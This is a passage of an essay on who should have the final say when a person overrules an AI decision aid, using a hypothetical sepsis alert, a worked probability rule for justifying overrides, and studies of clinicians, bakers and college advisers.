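# Who should have the final say when a person overrules an AI system

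## What overruling an AI system means and who is involved

A person overrides an AI system by making a decision that contradicts its output. A judge overrides a risk score when she releases a defendant whom the software rated likely to reoffend. A bank employee overrides a credit model by granting a loan that the model would have refused. AI systems now produce scores, warnings and recommendations in medicine, criminal justice, finance and retail, and the organisations that use them usually allow someone to depart from the output because the systems make mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats overriding as one of several forms of intervention, along with halting a system, flagging a case, referring the decision upwards and sending the system back for retraining. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists overriding an output alongside disregarding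 and reversing it.

A clinician overrides an AI system by withholding treatment after it gives a warning, or by starting treatment when it has rated the patient as low-risk. Someone who never reads the warning has not overridden it, because she has not decided anything. Someone whose objection changes nothing has not overridden the system either. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that when a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the corrected result should take effect. A person who can make an objection take effect has the final say, which is the authority to settle what happens in a particular case when person and AI disagree.

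### A sepsis warning and the people around it

In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses software to screen for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection for which early treatment is very important. The software calculates a risk score from each patient's electronic record every hour and shows a warning when the score passes a threshold. Hospital protocol then calls for blood tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. One evening a warning appears for a 68-year-old woman with a fast pulse and a high white-cell count. The nurse who opens the woman's chart has just learned from her daughter that she spent the night taking leftover steroid tablets and using an inhaler for her asthma. Steroids can raise the white-cell count, and an inhaler can quicken the pulse, but the record doesn't include either treatment. The nurse thinks the warning is probably wrong and goes to find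 the physician on duty.

The nurse is the end user, the person who works with the system at the moment of decision. The physician is a domain expert, someone with recognised training in the field of the decision. The software company is the system designer. It built the model and set the threshold and the response buttons available to the nurse. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and it wrote the protocol. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, EU law uses "provider" for roughly the designer's role and "deployer" for whoever uses a system under its own authority. The patient is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She can refuse treatment, but she has no way to respond to the warning and may never learn about it.

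One person can hold two of these roles. The nurse is an end user and also a domain expert, with a nursing qualification and years of experience with septic patients, even if the hospital ranks the physician's judgement above hers. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and checks it for errors in the same sitting. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, warn that a person who has to act for a process to run at all is part of that process and may lack the distance to oversee it. They suggest that someone further from the bedside should also review the pattern of decisions. An institution can hold two roles as well. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report on a sepsis model that researchers at UC San Diego developed and then ran in the university's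 two emergency departments, so the designer and deployer were largely the same institution.

In February 2026, Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported a real dispute between people in nearly the same roles. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis alert came up for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. This is Hart's account; the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case.

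The physician had the final say, because the physician's order settled the matter despite Hart's refusal. The invented nurse doubts that her patient has sepsis, whereas Hart, according to the magazine, objected to the fluids that the protocol attached to the flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, because a fault can enter at each stage and different people answer for each. If the nurse is right, the software's estimate was wrong, but Hart could be right even if the flag was sound, because the fault would then lie in a hospital rule that took no account of failing kidneys.

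### Advice, objection and reversal

What a person must do to overrule an AI system depends on what happens if she does nothing. At the invented hospital, the warning is advice, and treatment starts only when a member of staff orders it. The San Diego system works the same way. A nurse who opens the chart sees the alert and can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify a physician immediately. In the five months that Boussina and colleagues studied, nurses closed about 6 per cent of alerts without answering, and the system did not order anything in response.

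The hospital could configure the same software so that every warning places an order for antibiotics and fluids, which goes through after fifteen minutes unless the nurse or the physician cancels it. A nurse who is called away to another bed then in effect lets the treatment go ahead, whereas under the advisory arrangement the same distraction would have delayed it. Baum and Laux call an approval requirement a gate and a veto window like this one a switch, and they regard the difference as one of kind. An influential scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels, five and six, which suggests only a difference of degree. On Baum and Laux's analysis, a nurse who watches the countdown and lets it run makes no causal difference to that particular order, but she still vouches for it because she would have stopped a bad one.

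Or the software could start the fluids through a connected pump and leave the staff to stop or reverse its action. By the time anyone objects, some of the fluid is already in the patient. Health care has begun to move in this direction. Scientific American describes systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency queue with little human input. It also describes a pilot project in Utah that uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions. Physicians' associations have opposed removing human oversight there. Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that once an AI system acts on its own recommendations, the human may move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

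A person is in the loop when the system needs her approval for each decision. She is on the loop when the system runs by itself while she monitors it and steps in when necessary, as with both the fifteen-minute countdown and the pump. She is over the loop, as Darapaneni and colleagues use the term, when she sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in bulk, as a hospital committee might do each month. However, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, issued in 2020, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" to mean the same thing. It also describes a human out of the loop, who has no option to override the system, and gives the example of the ride-hailing company Grab, whose software allocates over 5,000 trips a minute.

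The phrase "in the loop" is imprecise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three traditions. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise the consequential act; and in machine learning, to give feedback for training the model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase now reassures people without specifying what the human does. Their complaint has force because, as Baum and Laux observe, someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so each time without real judgement, is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything.

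### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research on older automated systems, such as those in aviation, found that this bias leads people to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. There is also evidence of automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, although its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

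*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, describes algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, as the tendency to prefer one's own intuition to an algorithm's advice even after seeing evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. The review considers automation bias often the more dangerous of the two, particularly when the system is biased and the person checking it passes the bias on.

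A single decision rarely reveals either tendency. When the nurse in the example dismisses the warning, she may be acting on what the daughter told her, or she may have lost patience with the software after a week of false alarms and found her reason afterwards. The hospital's log will show the same click in both cases. Accepting the warning is just as ambiguous, since a nurse who does so may have examined the patient carefully or not at all.

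### Who decides, who sets the rules and who answers

Arguments about the final say often conflate three questions: who decides a particular case, who sets the rules for overriding, and who is responsible for the outcome. Gaube and colleagues separate the first two with an example from radiology. A radiologist who overrides the AI's reading of a scan decides one patient's case, while a governance committee that limits the AI's use to certain groups of patients affects every radiologist's future cases.

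In San Diego, even a single case involved two decision-makers. The nurse decided whether to alert a physician, which nurses did for over half of the warnings, and the physician decided on treatment. Both worked within rules set by the project team. The team had chosen a threshold that would catch 80 per cent of sepsis cases but produce many false alarms. It had also decided that an answer of "no infection suspected" would silence the alert for eight hours, and either of the other answers for twelve. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that alerts the nurse when the score exceeds 0.75. Between 0.50 and 0.75, it alerts her only if a language model lists severe sepsis among its five leading diagnoses and identifies a suspicion of bacterial infection. Otherwise the nurse sees no warning, and to override the system she would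 have to suspect sepsis unprompted.

Rules for muting alerts can matter as much as the model that produces them. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts for a time to limit interruptions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled the effect of muting using records from one regional health system in the United States. With muting, the software's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it fell to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. This is probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alarms early, and muting those alarms also hides later ones that would have been right. A nurse may therefore be right about a patient's condition when dismissing an early warning, but the muting rule may still cause harm later that day.

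The rules also determine whose disagreement counts. In 2023 Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relayed the account of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Although she had the relevant training, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override.

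The person with the authority to overrule an AI system may not be the one held responsible for the outcome. The same report raised the question of whether hospitals should discipline nurses who override an alert and turn out to be wrong. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found that nurses and acute care physicians saw the alerts as support and held the clinician ultimately responsible for clinical decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that an organisation stays accountable for what its AI system does even when it has assigned an employee to approve each step. If the woman with asthma turns out to have sepsis, an inquiry could begin with the nurse who dismissed the warning, the physician who agreed with her, the hospital whose rules allowed it or the company whose software issued the warning.

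Each party can claim the final say over the patient's treatment. The nurse can say that she was in the room and spoke to the daughter. The physician can point to longer training and the authority to order or withhold drugs. The software company can say that it tested its model on far more patients than either of them will ever treat, and that staff who can dismiss warnings will dismiss some that matter. The company would make overriding harder, or in some cases impossible. The patient may also want a say, since she will live with the result. The hospital has to choose among them, and its protocol will give someone the authority even if nobody there has considered who should have it.

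## What a person needs to know to justify an override

Whoever has the final say at the invented hospital will sometimes overrule the software, so the hospital needs a way to tell good reasons for an override from bad ones. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that a physician has no right to ignore an AI system whose use demonstrably benefits the patient. She may still reject a particular recommendation, and sometimes must, if she can argue that something else would be better for this patient. Whether she can depends on five kinds of knowledge, and lacking any one of them can leave an override unjustified: facts of the case that the system lacks, an understanding of the field, the system's record on similar cases, her own record, and the aims and values that the decision should serve.

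### Five kinds of knowledge

The nurse who heard about the steroid tablets knows a fact that the software's data don't include. Suppose instead that the physician on duty opens the chart without speaking to anyone, sees the fast pulse and raised white-cell count, and dismisses the warning because neither figure looks alarming to him. The software has already used both figures, and its designers fitted it to the outcomes of a great many patients with similar ones. The physician has no new information, so unless he has grounds for thinking that the software weighs such figures badly, he is only making the same assessment with less data.

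To justify an override, a person needs to know whether a fact makes the warning more or less likely to be right. One night of steroid tablets gives the nurse a harmless explanation for the high white-cell count. But months of steroid treatment also weaken the body's defences and can suppress a fever. A care assistant who knows only that steroids raise the white-cell count might hear that a man has taken them for years for his arthritis and persuade the team to drop the warning, even though his history makes a serious infection more likely.

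A person overriding an AI system needs to know how that particular system has performed, which is easy to confuse with the reputation of similar systems. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, missed 67 per cent of septic patients when outside researchers tested it. A physician who has read this might start antibiotics in a patient whom her own hospital's software rates as low-risk. If her hospital uses a different product that catches most cases, she has overridden it because of another product's failures.

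Published figures for the right product can mislead too, because they come from a particular group of patients. Hanhart and Zohar discuss IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In its main trial it detected 87.2 per cent of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, but the organisers had deliberately recruited extra patients who were likely to be ill. At those rates, a positive result would be right about 70 per cent of the time in a clinic where one patient in five has the disease, but only about 33 per cent of the time where one in twenty has it. A doctor who wants to overrule a positive result therefore needs to know how common the disease is among her clinic's patients.

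Most people know even less about their own record. A physician who has sent home dozens of elderly patients against a warning may be confident because she remembers no disasters, when some of those patients came back two days later and saw a different team, and nobody told her. Hanhart and Zohar argue that a clinician needs to know where her own recognition tends to fail, and they cite a decade of evidence that general training in reflection does not make diagnoses more accurate. One exercise that does help is going through the features of a case and asking which support the leading diagnosis and which count against it. They think it works because it draws on specific knowledge. For this physician, that might be the knowledge that she tends to miss infections in old people who have no fever.

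A person can also have the facts right and override for the wrong purpose. Suppose the law allows detention before trial only to prevent flight or further crime. The software rates a defendant as low-risk on both counts, and the judge agrees, but she detains him because the charge disgusts her. She has used a hearing about risk to punish someone who has not been convicted. Funer and Wiesing make a similar argument about medicine. Physicians may depart from a recommendation because of a patient's characteristics, preferences or abilities, but not because of how the hospital gets paid. On their view, physicians have discretion because it serves patients, so they may use it only for that purpose.

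### Meehl's broken leg

The classic example of a decisive fact that a formula leaves out comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in the 1950s defended statistical formulas against clinicians who preferred their own judgement. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives a certain professor a 90 per cent probability of going. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible person would drop the prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's data contained none.

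The broken-leg example is convincing because the fact is certain, the formula plainly lacks it, and everyone knows without any data that a broken leg tends to keep people from the cinema. Few real overrides are this clear. The steroid tablets explain the white-cell count fairly well, but a woman taking steroids for asthma can also have sepsis. Meehl thought that people should very seldom set a formula aside, and judges differ in how well they use the facts that a formula lacks.

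Meehl was arguing with colleagues who rejected the formula's starting point. The psychologist Gordon Allport had called it a fatal error to reason that, because 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Hanhart and Zohar similarly say that a system's accuracy across a population entails nothing about whether it has classified this patient correctly. Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) describes a gap between statistical findings and the individual, who may be an outlier.

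The nurse has to decide what to do for the woman in front of her, even though an average cannot settle a single case. If she knows nothing beyond what the software knows, she has no better estimate than the frequency among similar patients. The broken leg gives the sociologist a reason to abandon the 90 per cent estimate because it puts the professor in a different group, people who can hardly walk, few of whom go to the cinema. To justify an override, a person therefore needs to know a fact that changes the estimate enough to alter what they should do.

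### How far a new fact should move the decision

Probability theory gives a rule for the size of the change. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

posterior odds = odds given the AI's output × likelihood ratio of the new fact

The likelihood ratio is how often the fact occurs in patients with the condition divided by how often it occurs in patients without it. A ratio of 10 means the fact is ten times as common in patients with the condition. A ratio of 1 means the fact is irrelevant, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the condition. The ratio must cover only evidence the AI system has not already used, because otherwise the same evidence is counted twice.

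The person then has to decide whether the new probability is high enough to act on. If she acts and the patient is well, the cost is that of a needless action. If she does nothing and the patient is ill, the cost is that of a miss. With a probability p of illness, acting costs on average (1 − p) × the needless action, and waiting costs p × the miss. Acting is cheaper once p exceeds the threshold t:

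t = cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a miss)

Suppose a man comes to the emergency department feeling weak, and the software estimates his risk of sepsis at 5 per cent, too low for a warning. The hospital judges that missing a case does four times as much harm as treating someone needlessly, so treatment is justified when the risk is above 1/5, or 20 per cent. On the software's estimate, the man should wait. The nurse then notices that the skin over his knees has turned mottled, which the software cannot detect. If mottling is ten times as common among patients with sepsis as among those without it, the odds that he has sepsis rise from 1:19 to 10:19. The probability is now 10/29, or about 34 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the override is justified.

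The same observation may not justify an override if the software already has most of that information indirectly. Mottled skin tends to go with low blood pressure and fast breathing, and both are in the record. Among patients whose records look like this man's, mottling might be only twice as common in those with sepsis as in those without. The odds of sepsis would then rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10 per cent, and the nurse should not override. To raise the probability from 5 per cent to the threshold, a sign would have to be at least 4.75 times as common among patients with similar records who have sepsis as among those who don't.

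The same rule can justify withholding treatment from the woman with asthma. Suppose the warning means a 30 per cent risk of sepsis, or odds of 3 to 7. If a night of steroids and inhalers like hers is a quarter as common among flagged patients with sepsis as among those without it, her odds fall to 3 to 28 and her risk to about 10 per cent, which is low enough to withhold treatment. If it is 0.6 times as common, her risk is still about 20.5 per cent, slightly above the threshold, and the nurse should let the protocol run.

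Each of the five kinds of knowledge supplies or corrects one of the numbers. The private fact adds a ratio to the calculation, and the nurse uses her understanding of the field to estimate its size. The system's record shows whether patients with a score of 5 per cent develop sepsis 5 per cent of the time. Her own record shows whether she recognises mottling reliably or often sees it where others do not. The aims of the decision determine how much weight each kind of error gets. The table below varies these numbers for the man with mottled skin.

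| Situation | Risk before the sign | Ratio | Risk after the sign | Threshold | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software has no trace of the sign | 5% | 10 | 34% | 20% | Yes |
| The software has already used most of it | 5% | 2 | 10% | 20% | No |
| As above, but the software underrates patients like him | 12% | 2 | 21% | 20% | Yes |
| The nurse often sees mottling that is not there | 5% | 4 | 17% | 20% | No |
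| Failing kidneys make needless fluids three times as harmful | 5% | 10 | 34% | 43% | No |

No nurse does this arithmetic at a bedside, and for most signs nobody has measured the ratio that remains after accounting for the software's output. The rule is more useful for testing the reasons people give for an override. For example, "He looks mottled" is an incomplete reason until someone has asked whether the software's output already reflects the same information through his blood pressure.

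The calculation also compares only two options, but a hospital often has a third. At a risk of 10 per cent, the average loss is 0.4 from doing nothing and 0.9 from treating. A quick blood test that settled the question with a loss of 0.1 would be better than either.

### Whether the AI system counts as a peer

Under the rule, a person starts from the AI's output and adjusts it. Some philosophers have instead treated the output as another expert's opinion. Funer discusses a case from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens in which a dermatologist is 80 per cent confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm reports a different disease with similar confidence. Grote and Berens describe this as peer disagreement, meaning a disagreement between two equally competent parties about a claim in their field. On the equal weight view, the dermatologist should become less confident when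 she learns that a peer disagrees, while on the steadfast view she may keep her belief because her own beliefs have a privileged standing for her.

Grote and Berens think that deferring can look reasonable, especially for a novice, since the algorithm was probably trained on the opinions of several experts. But the dermatologist cannot find out why it gave its answer, and many such models have confidence scores that are higher than their accuracy supports. Funer calls the result a stalemate, because there is no common measure for comparing the physician's reasons with the algorithm's record of high accuracy. He argues that if she adopts an output she cannot interpret, she gives up her authority on that point, because none of her training helps her assess it.

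Treating the software as the nurse's peer is questionable. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that equal competence is hard to establish even between two people, and that the usual tests, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to software. Peers in the philosophical literature also tend to have the same evidence, but the nurse and the software have different evidence, which is why the nurse might have grounds for an override.

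Treating the system as a peer can produce the wrong decision. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the peer model as the simplest account of how clinicians and algorithms might work together. In one version, the hospital averages the clinician's probabilities with the algorithm's. The nurse reached her estimate of the mottled man's risk, 34 per cent, by starting from the software's 5 per cent and adjusting for what she saw. Averaging the two figures therefore counts the software's estimate twice. The result is just under 20 per cent, so the man goes untreated.

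In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave general practitioners realistic descriptions of hypothetical patients, along with advice from a validated calculator of cancer risk. On average, the doctors gave the algorithm's advice the same weight as their own judgement, and advice that contradicted them had nearly as much influence as advice that didn't. This was fairly open-minded, since earlier research had found that people tend to discount advice. Equal weighting is sensible when a doctor has no idea which is more accurate, but not when she knows that the calculator lacks a crucial fact, or that it has all of her facts and a better record.

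### What the disagreement is about

*I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) begins by distinguishing conflicts by their cause. In its hypothetical cases, a physician uses a diagnostic system for breast cancer. The first case is a mistake, in which the physician has copied a patient's earlier treatments wrongly from the file. The second is a malfunction, in which the system has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. The third is a disagreement, in which the physician sees no cancer in another patient, the system reports an early stage, and neither has made an identifiable error. Only the first two conflicts can be settled by finding the error and siding with whichever party did not make it.

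On their account, a disagreement is meaningful if it is open to debate. The physician must recognise that the other diagnosis is reasonable and that her own knowledge has limits. She must also understand how the system reached its diagnosis, at least well enough to see it as an assessment of evidence. They relax this condition if she deliberately asked the system to analyse images in a way that no human can, since she should then expect surprises. When a disagreement is meaningful, the physician may break the tie because only she can take responsibility for the result. But she must give adequate reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, as she would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion, even if she is willing to take the blame.

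Kempt and colleagues conclude that their proposal does not shift the burden of justification towards physicians, although they have by then accepted, on ethical grounds, that it does. Their earlier position is more plausible, since anyone who must give reasons carries a burden. A more serious problem is that the person at the bedside often cannot tell a malfunction from a disagreement until later. The requirement of understanding is also too strict for some systems. Kempt and colleagues class a conflict that fails their conditions as a mistake or a malfunction, but a system can be opaque and usually right, so a physician who cannot follow its workings should not conclude from this that it has malfunctioned.

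Pozzi and colleagues argue that people should establish what a disagreement is about before deciding who should prevail. They criticise general policies of deferring to the AI, overruling it or calling in another doctor, because each settles the disagreement without examining it. Their example is a 75-year-old with sudden shortness of breath, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no treatment and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences with blood thinners, is worried about taking them again. Medical guidelines do not settle which option is better.

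Dr Parker and PE-TER may differ over evidence, because she has seen and spoken to the patient while the system relies mainly on the scan. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, such as how much an old bleed should count. They may agree about the clot but differ over which risks of treatment are acceptable. Or they may differ over values, such as how much the patient minds the prospect of another bleed. More data about clots would not resolve a disagreement over which danger to guard against. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations are cautious, since one guards against a further clot and the other against bleeding.

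These distinctions fit the rule for overriding quite closely. A disagreement about evidence or its weight concerns the odds and the ratio, and another test or a look at past cases may settle it. A disagreement about risks or values concerns the threshold. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The system advises immediate admission, but the physician would let the patient go home with a follow-up appointment. If the physician accepts the system's estimate of the risk to the heart but thinks admission is too burdensome, the patient's view of a night in hospital might change her mind, but the system's accuracy gives her no reason to. If she thinks the estimate itself is too high, she needs evidence, which the patient's preferences don't provide.

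Pozzi and colleagues also hold that people need not always resolve such disagreements. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, and they say this would not overrule PE-TER, because its recommendation influenced her. But PE-TER recommended a full dose, so her decision is still an override, though a well-informed one. She can remain in doubt indefinitely, but she cannot delay the patient's treatment that long. If she works out what type of disagreement it is, she will know what to find out next. If there is no time to find it out, she has to choose based on what she knows.

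### Whether a hunch is enough

Kempt and colleagues require reasons, but experienced people often recognise a problem before they can explain how. Hanhart and Zohar cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that experts know more than they can tell. Pozzi and colleagues regard a clinician's trained gut feeling as valuable knowledge. They object to the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, who accept that such know-how may sometimes excuse a doctor for departing from a superior AI system but put the burden of proof on her.

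A hunch can go into the rule like any other evidence if someone has measured how accurate it is. Suppose a physician records whether each patient "looks septic" before she sees the software's score. Over a year, she records "yes" for 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis (80 per cent) and 80 of the 400 without it (20 per cent), so her hunch has a likelihood ratio of 4. It would raise a patient's probability of sepsis from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, which is not quite enough to justify treatment. A colleague whose hunches had a ratio of 5 would reach 21 per cent and could act. Both ratios would be smaller if the hunches were partly based on the same pulse and blood pressure readings that the software uses.

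An unexplained hunch can justify an override if the person who has it has a good enough record with hunches of that kind. Without a record, nobody, including that person, knows how reliable the hunch is. This standard is no harsher than the one many people apply to AI. Funer sets out the opposing view of the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that a system's proven accuracy is reason enough to use it even if nobody can explain its outputs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for many years without knowing how it worked, and they still have only a rudimentary idea of how lithium works. Anyone who accepts proven accuracy as sufficient for a model should accept it for a physician too.

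Funer replies to London that a patient can question a physician about her grounds but cannot question an opaque output. This is an advantage when the physician has an answer. If she can say only that the patient looks wrong to her, her judgment is about as opaque as the software's output and has probably been tested less.

Reasons that others can check also help the people who have to act on an override or review it. The physician who takes over at eight in the morning has to decide whether to continue the treatment, and "I had a feeling" doesn't help him decide. It also doesn't help the hospital tell an expert's recognition from impatience with false alarms. In an emergency, the nurse can act first and write the reason afterwards. Writing it down often turns a hunch into something more specific, such as "grey, and no longer finishing her sentences", which a colleague can check at the bedside.

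### Whether the AI must explain itself

If a person must give reasons for overruling an AI system's estimate, it seems fair that she should know the reasons behind that estimate. Funer argues that knowing them matters more when the stakes are higher. An opaque result may be acceptable for a narrow medical question, but a decision about continuing life support involves the patient's goals, so the doctor and patient must be able to see what the system has assumed about those goals. Funer and Wiesing do not require a physician to understand every recommendation, since medicine has long judged treatments by whether they work, but they add that an explanation can help her notice when a known weakness of the system affects a patient like hers.

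The nurse can apply the rule for overriding without an explanation of the software's score, but to avoid counting evidence twice, she must know what information the software receives and how far her new fact overlaps with it. From a list of inputs, she could learn that the software receives the blood pressure but nothing about the skin. Someone would still have to work out the remaining ratio from past patients with similar scores. The list becomes less informative as systems take in more kinds of evidence. If the hospital's software could also read the nurses' notes, the woman's score might already reflect her steroid tablets, and the nurse would have no easy way to tell.

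Experiments give little reason to require an explanation from the AI system before every override. In one randomised study that Hanhart and Zohar describe, clinicians who saw the output of a deliberately biased model became 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they had been on their own. Participants who also saw image-based explanations did no better, although the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased in this way. In another experiment, a visual explanation attached to correct advice made doctors from outside the specialty more accurate but did little for specialists. Pozzi and colleagues warn that an explanation may also give people a false sense that they have justified their decision. Many other things affect whether people catch a system's errors, but a person who doesn't know what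 kind of error to look for gains little from seeing which parts of an image the model relied on.

A person deciding whether to override an AI may find evidence to compare with its output more useful than an explanation of how it works. Hanhart and Zohar recount a study by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. When the AI marked something unexpected on a chest scan, radiologists in one department tested its finding against their own by scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and looking up earlier images. In the other two departments, doctors mostly accepted or dismissed the output without examining it. They had almost nothing further to look at in, for example, a single X-ray of a hand. The radiologists with the chest scans had no better explanation of the algorithm than their colleagues did, but they had more evidence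 about the patient.

### Being justified and being right

A justified override can turn out badly. Of 100 men with the same score and the same mottled skin, about 34 have sepsis and 66 do not. A nurse who gets all of them treated will be wrong about two-thirds of the time, but each override is justified because, on the example's scale, treating the 66 needlessly does 66 units of harm, whereas leaving the 34 untreated would have done 136. Kempt and colleagues write of the physician's "prerogative to be wrong" when she decides against the system. That prerogative makes sense for someone who weighed the evidence properly and was unlucky.

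An override can be correct without being justified. When most of a system's warnings are false alarms, a physician who dismisses one because he is tired of warnings will usually find that the patient is fine. He may then have more confidence in his judgement than it deserves.

The outcome of a single case is therefore weak evidence of whether the override was a good one. A hospital can learn more from the reason the nurse recorded at the time and from what happened to all the patients staff treated for the same reason. If about a third of the men with mottled skin turn out to have sepsis, the nurses have judged the sign correctly. If only one in ten does, the software had already accounted for most of what the nurses saw, and the next nurse who overrides it for that reason alone will not be justified.

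## The case for end users and the people affected

The nurse at the invented hospital learned about the steroid tablets because she was at the bedside when the daughter mentioned them. Being there is a reason to give her the final say, because she sees and hears things that nobody has recorded, can act before anyone further away knows what is happening, and sees what her decision does to the patient. This argument depends only on her presence and is separate from the claim her training gives her as a domain expert.

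### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning. He accepted that a planning board could obtain scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts, but he argued that much useful knowledge is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. A board cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to group together things whose small differences may matter. The knowledge also goes out of date while it is being passed to the board. Hayek concluded that the people who already know the circumstances should make the decisions.

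A sepsis model has some of the planning board's weaknesses. Its designers chose which parts of the record it would use, and it gives two patients the same score if those parts match. It updates the score only once an hour, but a nurse can notice between updates that a patient has begun to struggle for breath, and can stop the fluids if they are making things worse. The designers will find out much later, if at all, from outcome data.

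Hayek did not think local knowledge was enough. A manufacturer who uses tin also has to know that tin has become scarce, and he can learn this from the price without knowing the cause. An AI system's score could similarly help the nurse by condensing thousands of distant cases into one number. But prices change when people act on what they know locally, while the score stays the same until somebody enters the new fact in the record. Hayek's argument therefore supports giving the nurse both the score and the freedom to depart from it, though evidence is needed to determine how well people use that freedom.

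### What bakers and college advisers know

*When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) draws on interviews and almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe whose staff work with an AI system's forecasts. Like shop workers who change automated stock orders, the bakers often had information that the system lacked, and they overruled it deliberately. Some of their reasons came from their senses and immediate surroundings. Others did not serve economic efficiency but were central to the craft. A baker might keep making a slow-selling loaf because he thinks a proper bakery should have it.

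These reasons support the bakers' authority in different ways. If a baker can tell from the feel of the dough that a batch will fail, the chain can check his changes against what it later sold or threw away. Pride in the craft reflects a view about what the bakery is for. It cannot make a forecast more accurate, and changes based on it would look like mistakes if the chain judged them by sales. Sincere reasons can also lead to bad decisions. Schmitt and colleagues themselves note earlier evidence that people overrule algorithms because of unconscious biases and get worse results.

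A trial at Georgia State University shows more of what people close to a case know. The university randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to either ordinary advising or a more intensive programme with a computerised early-warning system, regular reviews of each student's degree plan and a small group of specially trained advisers. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed the advisers' logs of 5,269 meetings. The advisers recorded facts that few university databases would hold. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together. Another was at college because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go, and the adviser looked for courses that might inspire the student. A third had no permanent home while the family looked for somewhere to live. These circumstances were so varied that a few extra database fields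 would have captured little of them, and students may not want them in a database at all.

Schechtman and colleagues then tested whether the advisers' actions carried information beyond the administrative records. They paired students whose records at enrolment were nearly identical and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within the pairs. If the actions added no information, the swapped actions should predict the students' results as well as the real ones did. For five of the 20 kinds of action, the real actions predicted marks or re-enrolment better than the swapped ones. Those five kinds made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the analysis, so the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

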